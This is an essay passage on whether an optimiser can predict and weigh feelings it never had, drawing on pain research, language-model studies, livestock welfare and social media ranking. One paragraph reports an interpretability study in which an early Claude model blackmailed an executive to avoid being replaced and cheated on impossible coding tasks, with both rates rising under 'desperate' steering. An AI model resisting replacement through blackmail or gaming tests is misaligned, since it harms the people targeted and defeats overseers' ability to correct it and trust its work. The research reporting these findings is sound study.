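Some brain areas that respond to a person's own pain, including parts of the insula and the cingulate cortex, also respond when that person sees someone else in pain, which has also seemed to support simulation. In *Can We Share a Pain We Never Felt?* (2009), Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron scanned patients born unable to feel pain and found that these areas responded normally when the patients saw others in pain. The patients can't have been replaying a pain they had never felt, so the same activity in other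 people is poor evidence that they replay their own.

Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced Spontaneous but Relatively Normal Deliberate Vicarious Representations in Psychopathy*, studied people who have the relevant feelings but may not use them. They scanned the brains of 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 other men while the men watched clips of one hand caressing, hurting or rejecting another, and again while the men were touched in similar ways. When the men simply watched the clips, the brain areas involved in their own experience of touch responded less in the offenders than in the other men. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers told all the men to feel with the people in the clips.

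Having an experience therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will draw on it to understand others. Meffert and colleagues measured brain activity and didn't check whether anyone's judgements became more accurate, so the study doesn't show how much the offenders' lack of effort cost them as predictors. (Psychopathy comes up more often as evidence about motivation, since some people with it seem to understand suffering without minding it.)

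### Language models and the senses

Language models are trained on an enormous amount of what people have written about their senses. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested how much of sensory experience a model can reconstruct from text. They asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of pitches, loudnesses, colours, consonants, tastes and instrument timbres, each identified in writing, and compared the answers with people's ratings of the actual stimuli.

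The ratings correlated with people's in all six cases, though much more strongly for pitch and loudness than for timbre. The colour ratings were good enough to recover the colour wheel, in which purple lies between red and blue. GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text, showed no special advantage with colours.

These models are now several generations old. Even a perfect score would have a limit, though, because similarity ratings describe only how experiences relate to one another. If a map of colours arranged by similarity is symmetrical enough, flipping it swaps each colour with another but leaves all the distances, and therefore the ratings, unchanged. Philosophers disagree about whether two people's experiences could differ in this way, but if they could, researchers would not be able to tell from the data.

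*Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares models' and people's ratings of about 4,400 words. The models agreed with people most on ratings not directly related to the senses, such as how pleasant or emotionally arousing a word's meaning is. They agreed less on how much people experience what a word refers to through sight, smell or another sense, and least on which parts of the body people use to act on it. Models that had also trained on images did better on features related to vision.

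The results are compatible because the tasks were very different. Marjieh's models compared items within a narrow domain that people have described thoroughly, with charts and numbers. Xu's models had to rate how much thousands of ordinary things involve the nose or the foot, which people rarely write down because everyone knows it. Images helped, which suggests that some of the gap comes from missing information, as it may for blind people and bananas. A photograph gives a model data about how things look without necessarily giving it an experience of seeing them.

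The models matched some features comparatively well, including how good or bad something feels. People often write about what they like, dread and regret. An optimiser that learns from text may therefore be better at predicting whether an experience is unpleasant than at predicting the sensations that make it up.

### Emotion concepts inside Claude

Ratings measure a model's output but don't show how the model produces it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. They listed 171 words for emotions and, for each one, had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion. As the model processes text, its internal activity at each point can be written as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged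 these numbers over the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a direction, or vector, for each emotion, which they could use to measure how strongly new text activated it.

The vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active. The user was cheerful in both versions, so the vector was tracking the danger and the reply it called for rather than the user's mood.

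The arrangement of the vectors also resembles the way people rate emotions. The vectors differed most along a direction running from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in a study of people, position along this direction correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since much simpler methods of analysing word meanings might produce a similar arrangement.

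To find out whose emotions the model was representing, the researchers used dialogues in which the two speakers' feelings varied independently. The model had one set of vectors for the current speaker's feelings and another, almost at right angles to the first, for the other speaker's. It can therefore represent an angry customer and a calm assistant in the same conversation without confusing them. Neither set was specific to the human or the assistant, and the same pattern appeared when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". When a text said that one friend was calm and another was not, and later mentioned "her", the model's representation of that friend's emotion became active again.

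The researchers found no vector that stayed active for as long as a character had a feeling. They trained a classifier to detect such a lasting state, and on dialogues like those in its training data it correctly named a hidden emotion 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. On ordinary documents, though, the passages it picked out had little emotional content. The model seems to look up a character's feelings from earlier text when it needs them.

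According to simulation theory, people start with their own emotions and use them to understand others. Claude seems to have developed in the opposite order. A model first learns to predict text about all sorts of people, which is easier if it represents what they feel, and only later learns to play an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model largely inherits its emotion concepts from the first stage and applies them to the assistant as one more character.

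The researchers also added vectors to the model's activity or subtracted them, which is called steering, and showed that this changes what the model does. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that its company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. The early version blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs without steering, in 72 per cent with a small amount of the "desperate" vector added, and in none with the same amount of "calm" added. In programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering against desperation to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it.

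The "desperate" vector is good evidence of a functional model. It responds to what makes people desperate and leads the model to act as desperate people do, so it works as an inner variable and not merely as a label for words. But the steering experiments tested how the vector affects the model's own behaviour, not whether the model would predict a desperate person's behaviour less accurately without the vector.

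Tests of emotional understanding come closer to measuring accuracy. In *Large Language Models Are Proficient in Solving and Creating Emotional Intelligence Tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models five standard tests, with questions such as what someone in a described situation probably feels. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in the studies that originally validated the tests. The situations were described in writing, and the patients who cannot feel pain also did as well as everyone else with written descriptions.

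Two critiques deny that Claude has emotions in any full sense. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that an emotion has to reorganise how a system works. Fear, for example, narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the episode lasts. They see nothing comparable in Claude, where an emotion vector influences the next word in the same way as any other feature of the text. They add that brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so finding a consistent pattern for fear in Claude suggests a learned concept of fear more than a state of fear. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that a model trained on human writing may simply inherit the relations between fear, anger and shame that the writing contains. Steering one of these concepts would change the model's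 output because the model uses them to predict text.

If these critics are right, Claude is a better example of a predictor that lacks the experience. Neither of them disputes that Claude represents emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that Claude feels any, and say their work doesn't address whether it could, so it may still have some experience of its own. The study does show that a system trained to predict words developed variables for feelings, and kept them separate for different speakers, although nobody had told it to.

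### Centaur

Choices are easier to check than feelings. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B trained to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. The training data were text versions of 160 experiments, covering 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. Most of the experiments studied learning and decision-making, for example by having people choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Training left the original parameters unchanged and adjusted only a set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of their number.

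The researchers set aside a tenth of the participants in each experiment and scored the model on the probability it gave to each choice those participants made. They report the average negative logarithm of this probability, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a collection of specialised cognitive models 0.56. The table converts the scores back into probabilities, using the geometric mean, and includes three tests on experiments unlike those in the training data.

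| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar game with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning problems | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues could compare them, but the margin was modest. The comparison also put the specialised models at a disadvantage, because it used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas researchers normally fit such models to each person separately (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*).

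Binz and colleagues also had Centaur simulate participants guessing how another player would act in economic games. Like the human participants, it predicted human players well (64 per cent accuracy) and artificial agents with matching statistics badly (35 per cent). Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that Centaur has captured something specific to people.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition". A theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes. They argue that Centaur could learn to reproduce even these if trained on made-up data that contained them. The trained Centaur may still predict people better than it predicts artificial players, even if its design would have let it fit either.

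*Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Bowers and colleagues, adds that Centaur produces "wildly implausible behaviour" when given absurd instructions or simple changes to an experiment. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the team's tests found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from a person's. Cathleen O'Grady reported in *Science* in 2025 that it could recall as many as 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, say its fundamental limitation is in how it understands instructions.

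Namazova and colleagues found a problem that matters more for an optimiser. Centaur predicts one step at a time, using a record of everything the person has done so far. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times. Halfway through, the better machine becomes the worse one, and a few turns later the person notices and makes their only switch. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous choice will get 98 of the 99 choices after the first right. If it had to make all the choices itself, it would never switch, because it has no representation of what the person was responding to.

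When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur make its own choices in a task like this, those choices shifted only weakly after the machines swapped, and in some runs they didn't shift at all. The original Llama was worse at predicting each choice but behaved more like the model that had generated the data. Centaur also made many more errors than people do in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training and in which the rule for sorting cards changes without warning.

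Binz and colleagues had reported better results when Centaur ran by itself. In a task where people sometimes try an uncertain option to learn about it, Centaur earned about as much as people did and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues used a version of the same task and found that, unlike people, Centaur didn't explore more when it had more turns left to use what it learned. The two teams measured different things, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but a simulation of people in this task should account for the number of turns left, because it affects how useful exploring is.

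Centaur is worse at predicting people's choices when it has no record of their actual choices to correct its forecasts. A planning agent needs this kind of prediction when it considers doing something new, because no such record exists.

Centaur's internal activity also predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) doubt this shows that Centaur had learned to work as people do. They report that other language models, given information about the task but no training on it, predicted people's choices almost as well as Centaur, and that models without this training could also match brain activity closely. They call it an "ascription fallacy" to conclude from similar output that a machine works by similar means.

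One result in the Centaur paper shows that a model can predict people's choices better than researchers can explain them, and that its predictions can then help improve the explanation. People had to choose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, produced the explanation that people count the good ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. This rule explained the choices better than the strategies psychologists had proposed, but it scored 181.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. Binz and colleagues found that in the cases Centaur predicted and the rule did not, people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, the score fell to 71.7.

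A short functional model that a person can read predicted these choices as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion parameters. Centaur's predictions came first, but without an explanation. Its failures elsewhere also look like gaps in functional knowledge. A good functional model of human memory would include its limit of a few digits, and adding that limit doesn't require knowing what forgetting feels like.

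Centaur leaves most questions about feelings open, because its training data record which button people pressed and not whether they were bored, anxious or in pain. It could predict those choices without modelling any mood that didn't affect them, just as the barn controller could leave out fear that didn't affect yield.

### What the missing experience costs

Patients who cannot feel pain judged other people's pain as well as anyone when they had a description or could see a face. Blind adults reasoned well about colours that they had heard others discuss all their lives, and language models do best on what people often write about. In each case, people who had the experience had already supplied the information. All three were less accurate where they had less of this information. The patients did worse on injuries without these cues, blind adults on the colours of particular things, and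 language models on what bodies do.

The errors may also lean in one direction. The patients rated the silent injuries as less painful, as well as rating them less consistently. A machine might offer an anaesthetic whenever it predicts that a procedure will hurt by 4 or more out of 10. If its forecasts are always 2 points too low, and real pain is spread evenly from 0 to 10, it will offer nothing to the one patient in five whose pain is between 4 and 6. Averaging the forecasts of a hundred such machines would not help, because they would all be too low by the same amount.

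A machine that consistently forecasts patients' pain 2 points too low can correct the error without feeling anything. If patients report their pain afterwards, it can learn to add 2 to every forecast. Random errors are harder to remove, because the machine has to identify which features of a procedure its forecasts leave out, but more reports would help with that too.

All these predictors depended on beings who had the experience and could communicate it. Dennett's Martians were supposed to make their predictions from physics alone, and none of the research comes close to testing that. The closest real case is an animal that can't describe its pain and whose face people read badly. Anyone predicting how much an injury hurts such an animal is in much the same position as the patients watching the silent clips, and for many species nobody can supply the missing ratings.

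## Behaviour as a stand-in for experience

A steer cannot say how frightened it is, and social media companies rarely ask people how a post made them feel. Farmers and companies mostly rely on measurements such as the weight of a carcass or the number of clicks on a post. Someone who cares about the steer or the reader may hope that these figures also show how well the animal or person is doing. A proxy is a measurable quantity that an optimiser pursues in place of what somebody cares about. Some proxies do change with feelings, because feelings affect what an optimiser earns.

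### Stress that spoils beef

Fresh beef is normally a bright cherry red, but some carcasses turn out dark red or almost the colour of coffee. The meat trade calls this dark cutting, and stress before slaughter is one of its main causes.

Muscle stores energy as glycogen, a form of sugar. After slaughter, the muscle breaks down its glycogen and produces acid, which normally lowers its pH to about 5.6. An animal under prolonged stress has already used up much of its glycogen, so its muscle produces less acid. *Glycogen Supplementation in Vitro Promotes pH Decline in Dark-Cutting Beef* describes how, if the pH stays above about 5.8, structures in the muscle cells go on consuming oxygen, which leaves less for the pigment that turns red when it binds oxygen. The muscle also holds water differently and reflects less light.

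Dark cutting in beef is uncommon but expensive. *A preliminary nontargeted lipidomics analysis reveals greater acylcarnitine in dark-cutting beef* puts the rate in the United States at about 1.8 per cent and mentions rates of up to 13.5 per cent in Mexico. *Investigation of muscle-specific beef color stability at different ultimate pHs* reports that dark colour cost the American beef industry $165 million to $170 million in 2000. *Abattoir Factors Influencing the Incidence of Dark Cutting in Australian Grain-Fed Beef* reports that beef failing the pH standard costs the Australian industry about A$55 million a year.

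The companion paper *Feedlot Factors Influencing the Incidence of Dark Cutting in Australian Grain-Fed Beef* reports that abattoirs deduct an average of 59 Australian cents per kilogram for a dark carcass, or about A$195 for a typical 330-kilogram carcass. Feedlots produced just under 3 million carcasses in 2018, and dark cutting costs them between A$8.7 million and A$14.5 million a year, or about A$3 to A$5 for each animal produced. If these deductions were a feedlot's only reason to keep its cattle calm, it would pay at most about A$5 per animal to do so, however frightened the cattle were.

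Meat colour is also an incomplete record of stress. *The effects of shade on cattle mobility, behavior, and dark cutting* describes dark cutting as mainly a sign of longer-lasting stress. Using an electric prod in the last few minutes before slaughter is more likely to make the beef tough than dark, according to *Cattle and Pigs Are Easy to Move and Handle*. *Consumer Perception of Beef Quality* reports that stress before slaughter made beef less pleasant to eat even when its pH was acceptable. Beef from an unstressed animal can also be dark, because poor feeding on the farm leaves muscle short of glycogen too.

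Bruises are much more common than dark cutting. *Benchmarking current preslaughter management factors, welfare indicators, and meat quality outcomes* (Davis, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) covers 87,220 cattle at five American plants and reports bruises on about 70 per cent of the carcasses. A plant that judged its handling only by beef colour would miss most of these injuries.

### Handling designs that prevent fear

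Temple Grandin, a professor of animal science and a consultant to the livestock industry, has spent more than fifty years observing how people handle cattle. Her designs remove things that make animals stop or turn back. Grandin (1989) recommends painting a facility one colour, because livestock balk at sudden changes of colour or texture. In her designs, cattle walk in single file along a curved chute with solid sides, under translucent skylights that cast no shadows. The Western Producer's *Small details can be big beef for cattle* explains that the curve keeps them from seeing people or a truck ahead. Cattle may refuse to enter a dark box, but lamps must point away from them as they approach.

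These changes save labour as well as preventing stress. Grandin cites a 1982 study in which a circular pen and a curved chute cut the time spent moving cattle by up to half. In *Ensuring ethical production of beef*, researchers tested a redesigned path with walls of pressed cardboard. Workers had to force the animals along less often, and the animals had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood.

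To build such a chute, a designer needs a good functional model of cattle, including what they notice, what frightens them and what they do when frightened. Someone who wanted only to save labour could use the same model and build the same chute as someone who wanted to spare the animals. The two would disagree about a change that comforted the cattle but saved nothing. For example, the study of shade at an American slaughter plant found no link between shade and dark cutting, so a plant that cared only about the colour of its meat would have no reason to pay for shade, even if the cattle were more comfortable under it.

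### McInerney's curve

The agricultural economist John McInerney drew a curve to show when the interests of farmers and animals agree. In McInerney (2002), *Animal welfare: ethics, economics and productivity*, the horizontal axis is an animal's productivity and the vertical axis is its welfare as people perceive it. The curve starts with an animal in the wild. It rises as food, shelter, medicine and protection from predators make the animal both more productive and better off. Beyond a certain point, farmers can increase productivity only by making the animal's life worse, so the curve falls. At the far end, the animal is too stressed to survive. McInerney presents the curve as a way of thinking about the conflict, and nobody has measured it.

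An invented formula gives the curve a definite shape. Let productivity *x* run from 0 in the wild to 8 near the point of collapse, and let welfare be

20 + 6*x* − *x*²

Welfare rises from 20 in the wild to 29 when *x* is 3, then falls to 4 when *x* is 8. If profit keeps rising with productivity, a farmer who cares only about profit will raise *x* as far towards 8 as the law and the animals' survival allow.

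Suppose a researcher visits only farms where *x* is between 0 and 3. The animals on the more productive farms are better off, so the researcher might reasonably recommend productivity as a measure of welfare. Between 3 and 8, however, the animals on the more productive farms are worse off. People often call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when someone uses them for control. Productivity fails as a proxy here because the farmer pushes it beyond the range the researcher tested.

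The shape of the curve also suggests that the most intensive farms could improve their animals' lives cheaply. Reducing *x* from 8 to 7 raises welfare by 9, while reducing *x* from 5 to 4 raises welfare by only 3. McInerney expects real farms to follow this pattern. *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?* (McInerney, 2016) estimates that if kinder methods raised a farm's costs by 10 per cent, shop prices would rise by about 2.5 per cent, because the farm accounts for about a quarter of the price of food.

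Broilers, which are chickens bred for meat, are near the far end of the curve. In 2002, McInerney wrote that a typical broiler reached 2 kilograms in 40 days, down from 70. He mentioned ascites, a build-up of fluid in the abdomen, as a sign that the birds might be close to their limit. *Animal welfare and efficient farming* reports that farmers earn more when they keep more birds in the same space, although more of the birds go lame and suffer bruises and scratches.

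Crowding chickens can be profitable even when injuries reduce the profit from each bird. Suppose a farmer keeps 10,000 chickens in a shed and makes an average profit of 30 pence per bird. With 14,000 chickens, more are injured and the average falls to 25 pence, but the total profit rises from £3,000 to £3,500. The farmer has counted the injuries only as a loss of 5 pence per bird.

Cattle show a similar pattern. In *Problems with Congestive Heart Failure and Lameness*, Grandin reports that both problems have become more common in heavy, grain-fed cattle. About 8 per cent of cattle arriving at American slaughter plants were lame to some degree, mostly mildly, and a 2022 survey at one large plant found lameness in 32 per cent of the heavy animals. She recalls that almost none arrived lame twenty years earlier. Lame cattle are harder to move, so the industry bears some of the cost, but apparently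 not enough to reverse the trend.

Consumers who want better treatment for animals can make welfare profitable by paying for it. McInerney argues that they are paying for their own peace of mind, which depends on how they believe the animals live. Those beliefs may come from science, cartoon images or propaganda. A company that wanted only to please these customers would therefore need to understand their feelings better than the chickens', and might please them as much by changing the picture on the box as by changing the shed.

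McInerney goes further and says that animal welfare is not an attribute of animals. This is a reasonable way to explain what people will pay for, but a poor account of what happens to the animals. If a hen breaks her leg in a shed that no customer has heard of, she feels worse even though the customers' feelings don't change.

### Feeds that follow engagement

Social media companies also replace a broad goal with something measurable. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that the companies want to entertain people so that they stay and see advertisements, but a program can't use this goal directly to choose the next post. Programs therefore predict engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent watching.

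In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how well engagement matches what people feel and want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking program would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. They showed each participant both sets in random order and asked how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

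The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the recent ones. Differences are given in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings of the recent tweets varied.

| What participants rated | Difference for ranked tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger they felt | +0.27 |
| Anxiety they felt | +0.12 |
| Sadness they felt | +0.09 |
| Happiness they felt | +0.12 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
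| Author's hostility to the reader's or another political out-group | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |

The ranked tweets made people feel more of all four emotions, three of them unpleasant. Engagement therefore seems to reflect how strongly a tweet affects people more than whether the effect is pleasant. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked tweets to make people happier and less angry, because companies test their programs partly by whether users come back. This was the only one of their five main hypotheses that the results did not support.

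Participants slightly preferred the tweets ranked by engagement overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. But they wanted to see the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less than the recent political ones, and the ranked ones made them 0.37 standard deviations angrier.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that participant had rated. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed made people happier and less angry, sad and anxious. It also contained less political hostility, mostly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People's stated wishes were a better proxy for their feelings than engagement was, but a feed based on those wishes could still show people fewer opposing views.

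The experiment measured immediate reactions to single tweets, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues mention that a 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram, which followed people for up to three months, found that the ranking programs had no significant effect on hostility between political groups.

A later study of X suggests how a program that learns from people's behaviour could misjudge their values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values of 715 Americans with the values expressed in posts. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values (average correlation 0.302). But among posts from those accounts, X's algorithm tended to promote the ones that matched the user's values less (average correlation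 −0.150). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and a repeat of the study found a very slight match for Republicans.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the explanation. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but often replied to posts that didn't. X's ranking can count a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so if someone replies to argue, the program may show them more to argue with. The researchers have not yet tested this mechanism directly, and they had engagement data for only 149 participants.

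*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings benefited consumers much more than showing everyone the same bestseller list, though some consumers gained more than others. The researchers estimated the benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay. This is a good measure when people choose what is good for them, but it would miss the harm when they buy something tempting and later regret it.

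### A choice between two posts

Suppose a program can show one of two posts. Per 1,000 showings, post A gets 100 clicks, and each person who clicks feels better by 1 unit. Post B gets 150 clicks, and each person who clicks feels worse by 1 unit. People who don't click feel no better or worse.

| | Clicks | Total effect on feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Post A | 100 | +100 |
| Post B | 150 | −150 |

A program that maximises clicks chooses B. Giving it a perfect model of people's feelings wouldn't change its choice, because the feelings make no difference to the number of clicks.

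They would matter if unhappy people left. Let *q* be the chance that a click on B drives someone away, and suppose each departure costs the program 50 future clicks. B is then worth

150(1 − 50*q*)

clicks in total, which is less than A's 100 when *q* is above 1 in 150. Now the program has a reason to predict distress, at least when distress makes people leave. If someone feels terrible every evening but keeps coming back, the program still has no reason to spare them.

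A program that maximised welfare would choose A if it had information about how the posts made people feel. It could not detect from the clicks alone that B was worse.

### What a welfare goal requires

An optimiser with a welfare goal has to estimate how its actions affect the feelings of everyone concerned. If it wants the largest possible total, it can score an action *a* with the formula

W(*a*) = Σ *pᵢ* E[*vᵢ* | *a*]

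Here *pᵢ* is the probability that being *i* feels anything, and *vᵢ* is its valence, or how good or bad its experience is, if it does feel. E[*vᵢ* | *a*] is the average valence the optimiser expects after action *a*, and Σ adds the results for every being. Someone who gave priority to the worst off would combine these numbers differently but would still need them.

To fill in the formula, the optimiser must know:

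- which beings feel
- whether each state is good or bad for the being that has it
- how intense the state is, on a scale common to all the beings
- what causes the state, and so how each action would change it

Behaviour often shows whether a state is good or bad. *Welfare of cattle at slaughter* recommends counting how many cattle bellow and how many try to escape, on the grounds that cattle vocalise during handling only when something is aversive or threatening. But a being may approach something it doesn't like, as people do when they reply to posts that annoy them. Lewis's madman, whose pain makes him snap his fingers, would give no useful sign of that pain.

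Intensity matters because a few strong feelings can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose a third post, C, also gets 150 clicks. It makes 140 people feel better by 1 unit and 10 people feel worse by 10 units. An optimiser that only counted happy and unhappy people would rank C above A, since C leaves 130 more people happy than unhappy and A leaves 100. If it also weighed intensity, it would rank A above C, because C's total is +40.

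An optimiser that doesn't model how feelings cause their outward signs might change the signs without changing the feelings. If a slaughter plant rewarded a machine for every animal that stayed quiet, the machine could earn the reward by holding the animals' mouths shut. A machine that modelled fear as the cause of the bellowing could predict that this wouldn't make the animals less afraid. Surveys have the same weakness, because influencing people's answers might be easier than making them happier. An optimiser with a welfare goal therefore still has to use behaviour, reports and physiology as evidence about feelings, and detect when its own actions have made that evidence unreliable.

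### Whether it must know what the states are like

In *Consciousness*, Magnus Vinding argues that a being without experiences could not match the wisest humans. Wisdom includes judging ethical questions, such as whether anything about suffering makes reducing it more urgent than making happy people happier, or whether extreme suffering should come before everything else. Vinding thinks nobody can give an informed answer to these questions without knowing what suffering is like. He adds that a being without experiences has none to report, so it could not make even the basic observations a science of consciousness needs.

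Even if Vinding is right that someone has to know what agony is like to judge how much it matters, that person needn't be the optimiser. People who have been in agony could decide that no number of mild headaches outweighs it, and the optimiser could follow this rule without having felt either. Vinding has a stronger case if the optimiser must answer the ethical questions by itself, since it would then need a reason to trust one person's judgement over another's.

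The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She asks how people can rationally choose an experience unlike any they have had, such as tasting durian for the first time or becoming a parent. Standard decision theory requires a person to put a value on each possible outcome. Paul argues that if a woman wants to base the decision on what being a parent would be like for her, she can't work out that value, because she doesn't yet know what it would be like. Having a child may also change what she cares about, which leaves her unsure whether to go by her present preferences or her future ones.

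An optimiser that had never felt anything would be in this position with every experience. The natural reply is that it needs only the value of an experience, which it can learn from beings who have had that experience. Suppose a patient who has had both a migraine and a broken wrist is indifferent between one hour of the migraine and three hours of pain from the broken wrist. If the badness of pain adds up over time, the migraine is three times as bad per hour. The optimiser can use this ratio to decide which patient to treat first, just as it could use the severity of pain to predict who would ask for a painkiller.

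Paul is wary of relying on other people's reports. A survey might tell the woman how satisfied parents like her tend to be, but if she decided on that basis alone, she would set aside her own view of her future. This is a serious worry for someone choosing how to live, but it matters less for an optimiser choosing on behalf of others, because it won't have the experience itself, and the people who will may be able to say what they want.

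Rankings and ratios aren't enough for an optimiser to compare the experiences of different beings. Two patients might both say that a migraine is three times as bad as a broken wrist, even though one feels every pain twice as strongly as the other. They would make the same choices between their own pains. Knowing what a migraine is like doesn't solve the problem either, since a doctor who has had one knows only how bad hers was. She may assume that other people's migraines are similar because their bodies are, but a machine could make the same assumption.

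Officials have to compare policies before this problem is solved. *Provision of a method for the economic valuation of animal welfare benefits* (Bennett, Balcombe and Maggs, 2025), which the British government commissioned, develops a standard way of valuing improvements in animal welfare. According to Foodservice Footprint's *Willing to pay for higher welfare*, the resulting tool gives a score out of 100, and the government used it to help inform its animal welfare strategy. A shared scale makes comparisons explicit and consistent. But whether ten points would mean as much to a hen as to a pig depends on the scale's assumptions, and the animals can't tell us if those assumptions are wrong.

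The reply to Paul also depends on somebody having had the experience. If engineers built a mind with a kind of feeling that no human or animal had ever had, the optimiser could not ask anyone about it beforehand. An optimiser that could itself feel pain or joy would not necessarily do better, because the new feeling might be like neither. The optimiser would have to estimate the feeling's value from its functional similarities to known feelings, or ask the mind after it was built.

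### Why behaviour cannot settle which beings feel

An optimiser can ask a patient how bad a migraine is because it already assumes that the patient can feel. Behaviour alone can't justify this assumption for every being. Someone who is awake but completely paralysed may be in pain and show no sign of it. A language model has learned from human writing how people talk about pain, so it could produce a convincing complaint whether or not it felt anything.

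The problem can be put in terms of probability. Let F mean that a being feels and B mean that it behaves in a certain way. Bayes' rule says

Pr(F | B) / Pr(not F | B) = [Pr(B | F) / Pr(B | not F)] × [Pr(F) / Pr(not F)]

The ratio in the first brackets is how many times more likely the behaviour is if the being feels than if it doesn't. If the behaviour is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and observing it doesn't change the probability that the being feels. The ratio for the language model's complaint is probably close to 1.

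For animals, the ratio depends on what one thinks experience does. Suppose a farmer is considering a fly trap that would spare each of 100 cows 1 unit of irritation. If flies feel, it would also cause each of 10,000 flies 0.1 units of distress. The gain is 100 units and the expected loss is 1,000*p* units, where *p* is the probability that flies feel, so the farmer should use the trap only if *p* is below 0.1.

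The farmer starts with *p* at 0.05. Suppose injured flies protect their wounds, and the farmer learns this. If flies that feel are four times as likely to do so as flies that don't, *p* rises to about 0.17 and the farmer should not use the trap. If both are equally likely to do so, *p* stays at 0.05 and the farmer should use it.

Watching more flies would give a better estimate of how often they protect their wounds, but not of how often they would do so if they felt nothing, because nobody has a group of flies known to lack feelings. The farmer needs a theory of which physical or functional states are felt, and theories of consciousness differ on that even when they predict the same behaviour.

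## Whether an accurate model of a suffering being would itself suffer

A detailed enough model of a frightened animal might itself be frightened. If so, an optimiser that built one would create another feeling being just by trying to predict the animal.

A commenter with the username Kawoomba argued along these lines in the 2013 exchange between Pearce and Yudkowsky. A very capable paperclip maximiser, Kawoomba said, could model simpler agents with almost no error, so some part of it would be functionally the same as the agent it was modelling. Anyone who rejects zombies should then accept that this part feels whatever the agent feels. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

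1. A good enough model of a being is functionally the same as that being.
2. Whatever is functionally the same as a being has the same experiences.
3. So a good enough model of a suffering being suffers.

### Same answers, different workings

Yudkowsky agreed that a paperclip maximiser would quite likely contain models that feel. He denied that accurate prediction guarantees such feeling, because a much simpler process can sometimes give the same answers. He gave the Goodstein sequence as an example.

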